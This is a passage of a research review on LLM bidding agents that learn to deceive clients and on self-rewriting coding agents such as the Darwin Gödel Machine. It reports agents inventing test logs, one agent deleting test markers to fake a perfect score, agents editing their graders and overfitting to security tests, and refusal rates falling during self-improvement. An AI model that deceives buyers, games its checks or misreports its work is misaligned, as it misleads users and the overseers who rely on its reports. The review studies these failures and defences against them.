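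The arena had 50 such scenarios, and the bidders were six large models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. GPT-4o played the client and, in a separate role as auditor, compared every statement with the bidder's private profile. The bidders changed only their written instructions, not their own code. After a contest, a bidder received the result, reviewed what it could have done better and wrote itself a new strategy.

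The table shows the results when the agents' instructions didn't mention deception. A contest counts as deceptive if the agent made at least one false claim.

| Model | Contests won, before | Contests won, after | Deceptive contests, before | Deceptive contests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 8% | 44% | 88% | 94% |
| DeepSeek | 4% | 20% | 84% | 92% |
| Kimi | 2% | 32% | 88% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
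| Grok | 10% | 40% | 86% | 90% |
| Gemini | 4% | 36% | 90% | 96% |

When the instructions allowed deception, win rates rose from 0–12% to 24–56%. Deception was present in 90–98% of contests both before and after the rise.

The agents were already deceptive before they revised anything, though Ying and colleagues describe the result as the spontaneous emergence of deception. When the agents had no explicit permission to lie, revision raised the rate of deception by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

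Some of the apparent improvement in win rates may reflect how the team ran or counted the contests. The "before" figures match the results of contests in which each agent made a single pitch. The client had to choose one of the two bidders in those contests, yet no model won more than 12% of the time, whether it bid first or second. The paper doesn't account for the remaining wins.

The share of turns that contained a false claim, which rose from 64% to 78% for GPT-5, has a similar problem. Under the paper's formulas, this share should equal the share of deceptive contests when contests have one turn each, but the share of turns started at 64% and the share of contests at 94%.

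Using one model as both client and auditor is a smaller concern, because only the auditor saw the private profiles. Two human experts reviewed 50 contests and agreed with the client's choice of winner in 96% of them, and their judgments about deception were also close to the auditor's. Still, the agents were learning to please one particular buyer, GPT-4o, which was instructed to consider whether each bidder had promised to meet the requirements, what value it offered and whether it sounded trustworthy. Under those criteria, a junior developer who admits to needing 21 days will probably lose to anyone who promises to finish in 14.

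### Advice to be honest or deceptive

Ying and colleagues also tried steering the revision. In the honesty-guided version, they told agents not to lie, because being caught would ruin their reputation. In the deception-guided version, they told agents to win at all costs. These tests used three models and 10 of the 50 scenarios, all with deception allowed. The table compares some of the results with those from the full set.

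| Revision | Scenarios | Model | Contests won | Turns with a false claim | False claims per contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | Gemini | 6% | 72% | 3.4 |
| None | 50 | Kimi | 0% | 64% | 3.9 |
| Neutral | 50 | Gemini | 46% | 82% | 3.7 |
| Neutral | 50 | Kimi | 30% | 70% | 3.9 |
| Honesty-guided | 10 | Gemini | 100% | about 40% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Deception-guided | 10 | Kimi | 90% | 70% | 5.5 |

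Honesty-guided Gemini won every contest, but it lied in fewer turns while making more false claims overall. Its wins therefore don't necessarily contradict the paper's subtitle, *When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins*. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as the extra rhetorical effort honest agents need to compete, but they define it as a count of deceptive claims. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a truthful bidder could win.

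The researchers then took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Unrevised agents won 11% to 22% of these contests. Gemini and Qwen won all of them with deception-guided strategies, while Qwen won six of the nine (67%) with its honesty-guided strategy. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers better than honesty. This is plausible because a deceptive bidder can promise to meet any deadline, while an honest one has to rely on real strengths that differ from job to job. But the evidence comes from very few scenarios, and the honesty-guided strategy still won at least three times as often as unrevised agents did.

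Deception-guided agents also became less willing to admit their deceptions. When asked to assess their own statements, agents in the other two groups acknowledged every deception the auditor had found. After deception-guided revision, Gemini acknowledged 67% and Qwen 70%. Ying and colleagues call this self-deception, but the agents had just been told to put winning above ethics, so they may have been continuing to deceive. Either way, asking an agent whether it lied is not a reliable check.

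### Whether deception is evolutionarily stable

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a term that John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in biology in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone uses it, a small group that uses any other strategy does worse. Write E(S, T) for the average payoff of a player using S against a player using T. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy T, one of these conditions holds:

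- E(S, S) > E(T, S), or
- E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T).

Under the first condition, newcomers do worse against the majority. Under the second, they do equally well against the majority but worse when they meet one another. This requirement is stricter than a Nash equilibrium, which only requires that no player can gain by switching strategies.

Suppose a contract is worth 10 to the bidder who wins it. Two bidders with the same strategy each win half the time, and a deceptive bidder beats an honest one 90% of the time. These invented numbers give the following average payoffs.

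| Bidder's strategy | Against an honest bidder | Against a deceptive bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 | 1 |
| Deceptive | 9 | 5 |

Deception is evolutionarily stable here because an honest newcomer among deceptive bidders earns about 1, while the deceptive bidders earn about 5. Honesty is not stable, because a deceptive newcomer among honest bidders earns about 9.

Ying and colleagues didn't show that deception is stable in the Bidding Arena. They would have needed to place honest agents among deceptive ones and compare their winnings, and the paper never defines "stable". Their main experiment also allowed only one revision, to avoid the effects of long-term drift. One revision can show that an agent improved against its current opponent, but it can't show that the new strategy would last, as a stable one must.

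The claim may still be true of this arena. Nobody checks the bidders' promises or punishes broken ones, so the real payoffs could well resemble those in the table.

### When competition serves the user

Collina and colleagues study a user who must choose an action without knowing some important fact. Several AI models have more information than the user, but each has its own objective for what the user does. In their example, a doctor consults models made by competing drug companies. Each model's objective includes both improving patients' health and getting the doctor to prescribe its own company's drugs.

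The theorem's main condition is that these biases roughly cancel out. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the hidden fact is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the payoff of model i. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every action and every fact

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

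Some weighted average of the models' preferences has to match the user's preferences to within a small error ε, apart from a constant, but no single model's preferences need to come close.

The next table gives invented numbers for two companies and two equally common types of patient. Each model gets a higher payoff from its own company's drug for every patient, but the average of the two models' payoffs equals the doctor's, so ε is 0.

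| Patient | Drug | Doctor's payoff | Company A's model | Company B's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Type 1 | B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Type 2 | A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Type 2 | B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The proof shows that the models can't be in equilibrium while the doctor does badly:

1. Suppose neither model reveals the patient's type, and the doctor always prescribes drug A. The doctor's average payoff is 0.5, company A's model gets 0.8 and company B's gets 0.2.
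2. Either model could start telling the doctor each patient's type. The doctor would then prescribe the better drug every time, whichever model had provided the information, and would average 0.6.
3. The average of the models' payoffs equals the doctor's payoff, so it would also rise to 0.6. At least one model must therefore gain.
4. Here company B's model would go from 0.2 to 0.6, so it has a reason to tell the truth. The original situation was not an equilibrium.

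If the match isn't exact, the user's payoff in any equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned model would give. With an ε of 0.05, the user loses at most 0.1.

The theorem also requires that all the models have the same information and that their makers decide in advance how the models will converse. The user must know how each model behaves and draw the best possible conclusions from what it says. A perfectly aligned model must also be able to tell the user enough to identify the best action. This last condition isn't necessary if the user tests all the models and then relies only on the best one.

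The models also have to respond to one another, or consulting several biased models may not help. In an example from Collina and colleagues, a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and the lawyers' preferences add up exactly to the judge's. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor's best plan is to reveal nothing, and the defence lawyer's is to present all the innocent clients and half of the guilty ones as innocent. The judge then reaches the right verdict only two-thirds of the time, no better than by convicting everyone.

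Collina and colleagues also tested whether the main condition is realistic. They had a language model rate movies using 100 variations of a prompt, then compared its ratings with the average ratings of real viewers. The best weighted average of the 100 versions had about 71% less squared error than the best single version. On moral judgments, where another prompted model stood in for the human, the reduction was about 52%. These results are encouraging, but they measure average error, while the theorem as stated requires a close match for every action and every fact.

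In small simulated markets, adding a second model usually helped the user considerably. *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, in the version presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that competition reliably helped when the main condition roughly held, but not always when that condition failed.

### Why the two experiments fall outside the theorem

The only goal of each bidder in the Bidding Arena is to be chosen, so its payoff can be modelled as 1 if the client picks it and 0 otherwise. The client's payoff depends on whether the bidder can finish on time, but the bidders' payoffs don't, so no weighted average of them does either.

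Suppose hiring the first bidder is worth 1 to the client if the bidder can do the job and 0 if it can't. Any fixed number will differ from the true value by at least 0.5 in one of these cases, so ε is at least 0.5. The theorem then guarantees only that the client's payoff will be within 1 of the best possible, which is true of every payoff between 0 and 1. Adding more bidders wouldn't help, because they would all have the same kind of payoff.

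El and Zou's models also learned only from whether the audience chose their messages. Collina and colleagues draw this distinction when they compare their work with AI debate, a proposed safety method in which two models argue and a person picks the winner. A debater's goal is to be picked, whereas the goal of the models in the theorem is to influence what the user does.

The experiments also fail to meet other conditions. The simulated customers didn't know how the pitches had been written. A client who understood the Bidding Arena would give little weight to a promised deadline, since every bidder has a reason to promise it. Neither experiment showed that the competitors had reached an equilibrium.

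The bidders also lacked the shared information that lets one model expose another in the theorem. A bidder may suspect that its rival can't finish the work in 14 days, but it hasn't seen the rival's profile. In contests where bidders could question each other over several rounds, 80% to 92% still contained deception when the instructions didn't mention it.

So neither experiment refutes the theorem. But the theorem offers little reassurance about markets in which sellers profit from a sale no matter how badly it turns out for the buyer. It would apply better if sellers' pay depended on how the sale turned out for the buyer, for instance on whether the work arrived on time.

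### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell models to be truthful, which El and Zou did in all three tasks. In the sales task, for example, they asked for a persuasive pitch that stayed true to the product description. Harm usually rose anyway, probably because training depended on the audience's choices and not on whether the message was true. The instructions may still have limited the harm, but El and Zou didn't train a model without them for comparison.

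Honesty-guided revision had mixed effects. Ying and colleagues found from the agents' reflections that Qwen decided to stop deceiving 90% of the time, but Kimi only 60%. The advice also warned agents about their reputation, but the arena kept no record of past lies, so an agent that learned from experience would discover that lying did not harm its reputation.

El and Zou propose checking for harmful messages during training and discouraging them. The reward would then depend partly on truthfulness, but a model penalised only for invented numbers could switch to false claims without numbers. Companies that offer training services can also refuse certain uses. OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

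Neither team tested two other remedies that would change the reward for deception: letting buyers verify claims before choosing, and penalising sellers whose lies are discovered later. El and Zou suggest that real users might do some of this checking, because they have outside knowledge that the simulated audience lacked.

The earlier payoff example shows how the two remedies differ. In the middle column below, a deceptive bidder who wins a contract later pays a penalty that averages 6. In the last column, the client checks each bidder's claims before hiring, catches half of the liars, and never hires the ones it catches.

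| Bidder and opponent | No consequences | Penalty afterwards | Checks beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest against honest | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Deceptive against honest | 9 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Honest against deceptive | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Deceptive against deceptive | 5 | 2 | 3.75 |

The penalty makes honesty evolutionarily stable, because a deceptive newcomer among honest bidders earns 3.6 while the others earn 5. But deception also remains stable, because an honest newcomer among deceptive bidders earns only 1 while the others earn 2. The newcomer still loses most contracts to liars, who are penalised later. Honesty would spread only if more than about 42% of bidders were already honest.

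To make honesty the only stable strategy, the average penalty per lie would have to exceed 8. If investigators caught one lie in five, the penalty for each detected lie would have to exceed 40, or four times the value of the contract.

Checks work better in this example when they happen before the client awards the contract, because an honest bidder wins it if the client catches its rival. Honesty then earns more than deception against both honest and deceptive opponents, so it can spread even from a small minority. This matters in a market like the Bidding Arena, where almost every agent starts out deceptive and a penalty that could keep deception out of an honest market might have no effect.

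## Archives of coding agents that rewrite themselves

The bidding agents that learned to win contracts revised only their written instructions, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. It stores the resulting versions in an archive and picks the parents of new versions from it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it more than doubled its score on programming tasks, but that one version earned a perfect score on a test for made-up results by disabling the test. Newer systems solve many more programming tasks, and the most successful one described here comes with no safety measurements.

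### How the archive grows

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

The language model inside the agent stays fixed. What changes is the harness, the program around the model that contains its instructions, tools and working procedure. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each iteration then goes as follows:

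1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few existing children.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test and proposes a feature to add.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The system stores the child if it still runs and can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

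The agents can't change the rules for choosing parents and storing children. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, which require fixes to real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

### Why the archive keeps weak agents

A child doesn't have to improve on its parent to enter the archive. In a simplified version of the rule for choosing parents, an agent's chance of being chosen is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 20% and has none gets 0.20, so the weaker agent is twice as likely to be the next parent.

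Keeping an archive of agents lets the search escape dead ends. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, the agents improved more slowly, because one bad change held back every later agent.

The same rule can preserve faults. A child agent inherits any flaw that the tests don't reveal, as the copied networks of Jaderberg and colleagues do. Even if a later agent fixes the flaw, the older version stays in the archive and can have more children. In the SWE-bench run, one early agent with a better file-editing tool became the ancestor of a large group of later ones, and a hidden fault in that agent could have spread just as widely.

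The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that selection can also work against safeguards. Safety checks take time and make an agent refuse more requests, so a version that drops them may score higher and have more descendants.

### The agent that faked its test results

Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the record of earlier work grew very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool's command and result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one case, it wrote a log showing that six software tests had passed, though it had run none of them. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account from the company that co-developed the system, adds that the false log became part of the agent's working context and the agent later relied on it as evidence that its code worked.

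Language models often produce plausible text that isn't true, so this may not have been an attempt to deceive anyone. But an agent that treats invented test results as real will submit broken code as if it worked.

The researchers then asked the system to solve the problem. They had the harness insert markers into the record whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated these records would copy the markers into its own text, where a checking program could find them. On each of three tasks, an agent could score up to 1 point for not inventing any tool use and, if it managed that, up to 1 more for using real tools throughout.

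In a run of 150 iterations, agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and tried various remedies, such as deleting a claimed result when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes, but it still had the original problem. It had removed the markers that the checking program looked for from the record, despite an instruction not to change them.

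A hidden test can still give a false result if the agent can change the evidence the test uses. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking program from their agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the program was visible. Hiding it did not prevent the cheating, because the program relied on markers inserted by code that the agents could edit.

### How the family tree exposed the change

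The archive records each agent's parent and every change to its code, so Zhang and colleagues could compare agent 114 with its parent and find the lines that had disabled the test. The change replaced three marked entries for each tool call with a single unmarked one. A comment in the new code described this as a switch to a structured format, so a hurried reader could have mistaken it for routine cleanup.

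A perfect score after two changes was unusual enough to warrant a closer look. A trick that raised the score by only a few points would have been easier to miss, and a record of each agent's ancestry is useful only once someone suspects a problem.

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, searched more systematically for changes that made an agent seem better without improving it, or that broke rules about permissions, records or required checks. To test possible auditors, they planted pairs of edits in real code changes, one tampering and one harmless, in the same place. The language model GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

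They then used this model to audit published runs of several systems. HyperAgents can revise more of its own improvement process than the Darwin Gödel Machine can. AFlow searches for better sequences of model calls.

| System | Iterations with a suspicious change | Suspicious changes in the best agent's ancestry, average |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
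| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

In the first two systems, some suspicious changes from the first ten iterations were still in the final best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. This is the clearest evidence that faults can persist over many generations of agents.

The exact rates are much less certain. The auditor's false alarm rate applies to each edit, and one iteration can contain many edits. If a code change contained 15 harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3% chance of being misjudged, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 62%. The true false alarm rate is probably lower, because the planted harmless edits were designed to look like tampering. The auditor also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so some real cases may be missing from the table.

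Zhang and colleagues had reported no harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents. The audit doesn't necessarily contradict them, since it also counted inaccurate logs and missing checks, whatever their cause.

### What newer systems select for

Later systems choose parents differently or share more information between agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates a possible parent partly by how well its descendants perform. Group-Evolving Agents picks a small group of parents and lets them share records of their work.

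*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) goes further with Population-Centered Evolution. Before changing a parent, the system compares how all the earlier agents handled one of its tasks. In one case, 6 of 17 attempts at the same task had succeeded and 10 had produced no answer. The comparison led the system to add a step that checks whether an answer exists before the agent finishes.

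The best agents solved 72.1% of SWE-bench tasks and 96.7% of Polyglot tasks, up from 52.0% and 65.1% for the first agent. Group-Evolving Agents reached 68.9% and 90.8% with the same language models. The original Darwin Gödel Machine used older models, so its lower scores aren't directly comparable.

The system chooses parents by a mixture of performance and novelty, where performance means the share of test tasks solved. A child enters the archive if it meets three conditions:

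- It solves at least one of ten screening tasks on SWE-bench, or four on Polyglot.
- It produces at least one answer that isn't empty.
- It changes only permitted files, which exclude the evaluation code.

The archive never removes an agent. Yan and colleagues report no measurements of safety, such as whether the agents write secure code, refuse harmful requests or keep honest records, so the high scores are not evidence of how safe the agents are.

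Sharing information could also give faults a new way to spread. On Polyglot, children solved 72.9% of the tasks that some earlier agent had solved but neither parent had, compared with 44.6% under Group-Evolving Agents. Useful discoveries evidently reached agents outside the lineage that made them. A trick that exploited the scoring might spread the same way, though nobody has tested this.

A large archive can also depend on very few ancestors. In one Polyglot run, the same early agent was one of the two selected parents for all 16 later children. It had solved only 42 of 60 tasks, so a rule that kept only the best agents might have discarded it.

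### Safety loss during self-improvement

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety before and after several kinds of self-improvement. They use "misevolution" to mean unintended harmful changes that arise during the process, even without an attacker.

In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds working on SWE-bench and writing notes on the strategies that succeeded. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without these notes. The notes reduced its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights hadn't changed. Notes about ordinary programming tasks had apparently made the agent more willing to carry out any request.

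Other forms of self-improvement had similar effects. All the models that trained on tasks they generated themselves became less safe, and repeated tests of two of them showed a gradual decline. Agents that built and reused their own tools created or used tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases.

Memories of past success could mislead agents too. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an approach that had earned good feedback was wrong for a new request. In one, a medical agent offered reassurance and breathing advice to someone who had been shot. Leading models chose the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. Because the researchers wrote these cases to expose the problem, the figure doesn't show how often agents would make this mistake in ordinary use.

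These experiments didn't use an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) provides closer evidence. It adapts the Darwin Gödel Machine to reward code that both works and resists attacks, and compares this version with the paper's own method and with Meta-Harness. The table shows how much security improved over the starting agent, in percentage points. The unfamiliar tasks were not used to evolve the agents.

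| Method and what it rewarded | SecRepoBench, evolution tasks | SecRepoBench, unfamiliar tasks | BaxBench, evolution tasks | BaxBench, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, working code only | +3.3 | −3.4 | +3.6 | −7.1 |
| Meta-Harness, working and secure code | +16.6 | +3.3 | +14.3 | +3.6 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, working and secure code | +20.0 | 0.0 | +10.7 | +3.6 |
| Harmony Harness, working and secure code | +36.6 | +20.0 | +21.4 | +10.7 |

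On SecRepoBench, the Darwin Gödel Machine's entire security gain disappeared on unfamiliar tasks. Yu and colleagues found agents that had written the test's particular flaws into their own code. One assumed that every task involved the same kind of memory error in the same kind of text-processing code. The assumption worked often enough during evolution that the system kept it.

Each set contained only about 30 tasks, so a difference of 3 or 4 points is one task. The small losses in the first row are weak evidence that rewarding only working code makes the code less secure, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's drop from 20 points to zero is harder to attribute to chance.

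Harmony Harness kept about half of its gain. It maintains several agents that give different weights to security and working code, and it includes a step that looks for overly specific code and makes it more general. Yu and colleagues credit this step with preventing the fault they saw in the Darwin Gödel Machine, though the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

### Tests that the agent cannot edit

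Yu and colleagues also tested the agent without protecting the scoring files. The agent edited the program that graded it, and its recorded score was then 100% on every measure. Their normal setup prevents this by running each test in an isolated container and restoring the scoring files after every change.

These defences didn't prevent a different failure. In another run that used all of them, the system showed the agent the grader's raw error messages and kept any child that produced at least as much working code as before. The agent again scored 100% for code that was both working and secure, up from the starting agent's 46.7% on the same tasks. But when Yu and colleagues inspected the code, it was not secure. The agent had learned to pass these particular tests without touching the grader.

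Researchers have widely used tests on unfamiliar tasks, which can expose such overfitting, and the results suggest that the programming gains are mostly real. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, twice the starting agent's score, and Yan and colleagues' best agent solved 72.9% of 140 SWE-bench tasks that weren't used to evolve it. But a held-out programming test can't reveal unsafe behaviour that doesn't affect the answers.

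These tests also have to stay separate from the tasks used to select agents. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a system can gradually overfit if it uses the same tasks to gather experience, choose agents and measure the result.

### Checks before a child enters the archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine checks only that a child can still work as a coding agent before adding it to the archive. Yu and colleagues added a language model that reads each code change and estimates the risk that the change is too specific to the test tasks. Their system rejects children above a chosen risk level. It doesn't show the model the failures that prompted the change, because a model that sees them can justify almost any edit.

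To assess the judge, they designed a test that plants 11 kinds of overly specific code in real agents, along with four kinds of harmless code that looks suspicious. They don't report how many of the faults the judge caught. They also note that the judge may share blind spots with the model that wrote the change if both come from the same family. Even a good result would show only that the judge recognises the kinds of fault they thought to plant.

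*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way to tell whether selection itself favours risky agents. The paper presents a framework and has no experiments of its own. It classifies six problems: drifting goals, accumulating errors, contaminated experience, weakening safeguards, distorted evaluation and the inheritance of faults. It recommends measuring safety in each version, after each update, over long runs and across whole family trees.

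Their measure of selection is the average risk of accepted candidates minus the average risk of all proposed candidates. Suppose an agent proposes two changes, one that leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and another that does so 30% of the time. The average risk is 20%, so if the system always accepts the second, selection adds 10 percentage points. A designer who tested only accepted agents would see the 30% but couldn't tell whether the proposals or the selection rule had caused it. To measure the difference, the designer would have to keep the rejected candidates and test them too.

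### Retesting ancestors and deleting their descendants

Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to favour lucky agents. Yan and colleagues' best SWE-bench agent solved 75.0% of the evolution tasks when the system selected it, but averaged 70.3% when they repeated the test five times. An unsafe agent could likewise pass a single safety check by luck.

An archive lets researchers test old agents for newly discovered faults. None of these projects describes doing this routinely. Wang and colleagues reviewed old code changes but didn't rerun the agents or remove the suspicious ones.

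Deleting a faulty agent and all its descendants is the most drastic remedy, and none of the projects reports trying it. It could remove much of the archive when most agents descend from a few early ones. It might also fail if agents share information, because those outside the deleted line could already have copied the fault. Gong and colleagues instead suggest isolating the affected descendants, testing each one and keeping those that are safe. They also propose continuing the evolution after a repair to see whether the fault returns.

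### What a filter leaves behind

Any filter that removes the agents a detector flags will favour agents with faults the detector misses. Suppose an archive contains 80 honest agents and 20 that cheat, and a detector catches all 15 obvious cheats but none of the 5 disguised ones. Removing the 15 cuts the share of cheats from 20% to about 6%. If cheating doubles the number of children an agent has, and children behave like their parents, disguised cheats will make up half of the fourth generation after the removal. Without the filter, cheats would have made up half of the second generation.

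The filter delays the problem by two generations, but the detector, which caught 75% of cheats at first, now catches none, so cheating would appear to have disappeared. Agent 114 shows how this could begin. The detector could no longer catch its made-up results, and the system gave it the highest score.

A second detector that plays no part in choosing agents could help reveal hidden cheating. But once developers delete the agents it flags, it becomes part of the selection process, and they would need a new independent test to check the remaining agents.
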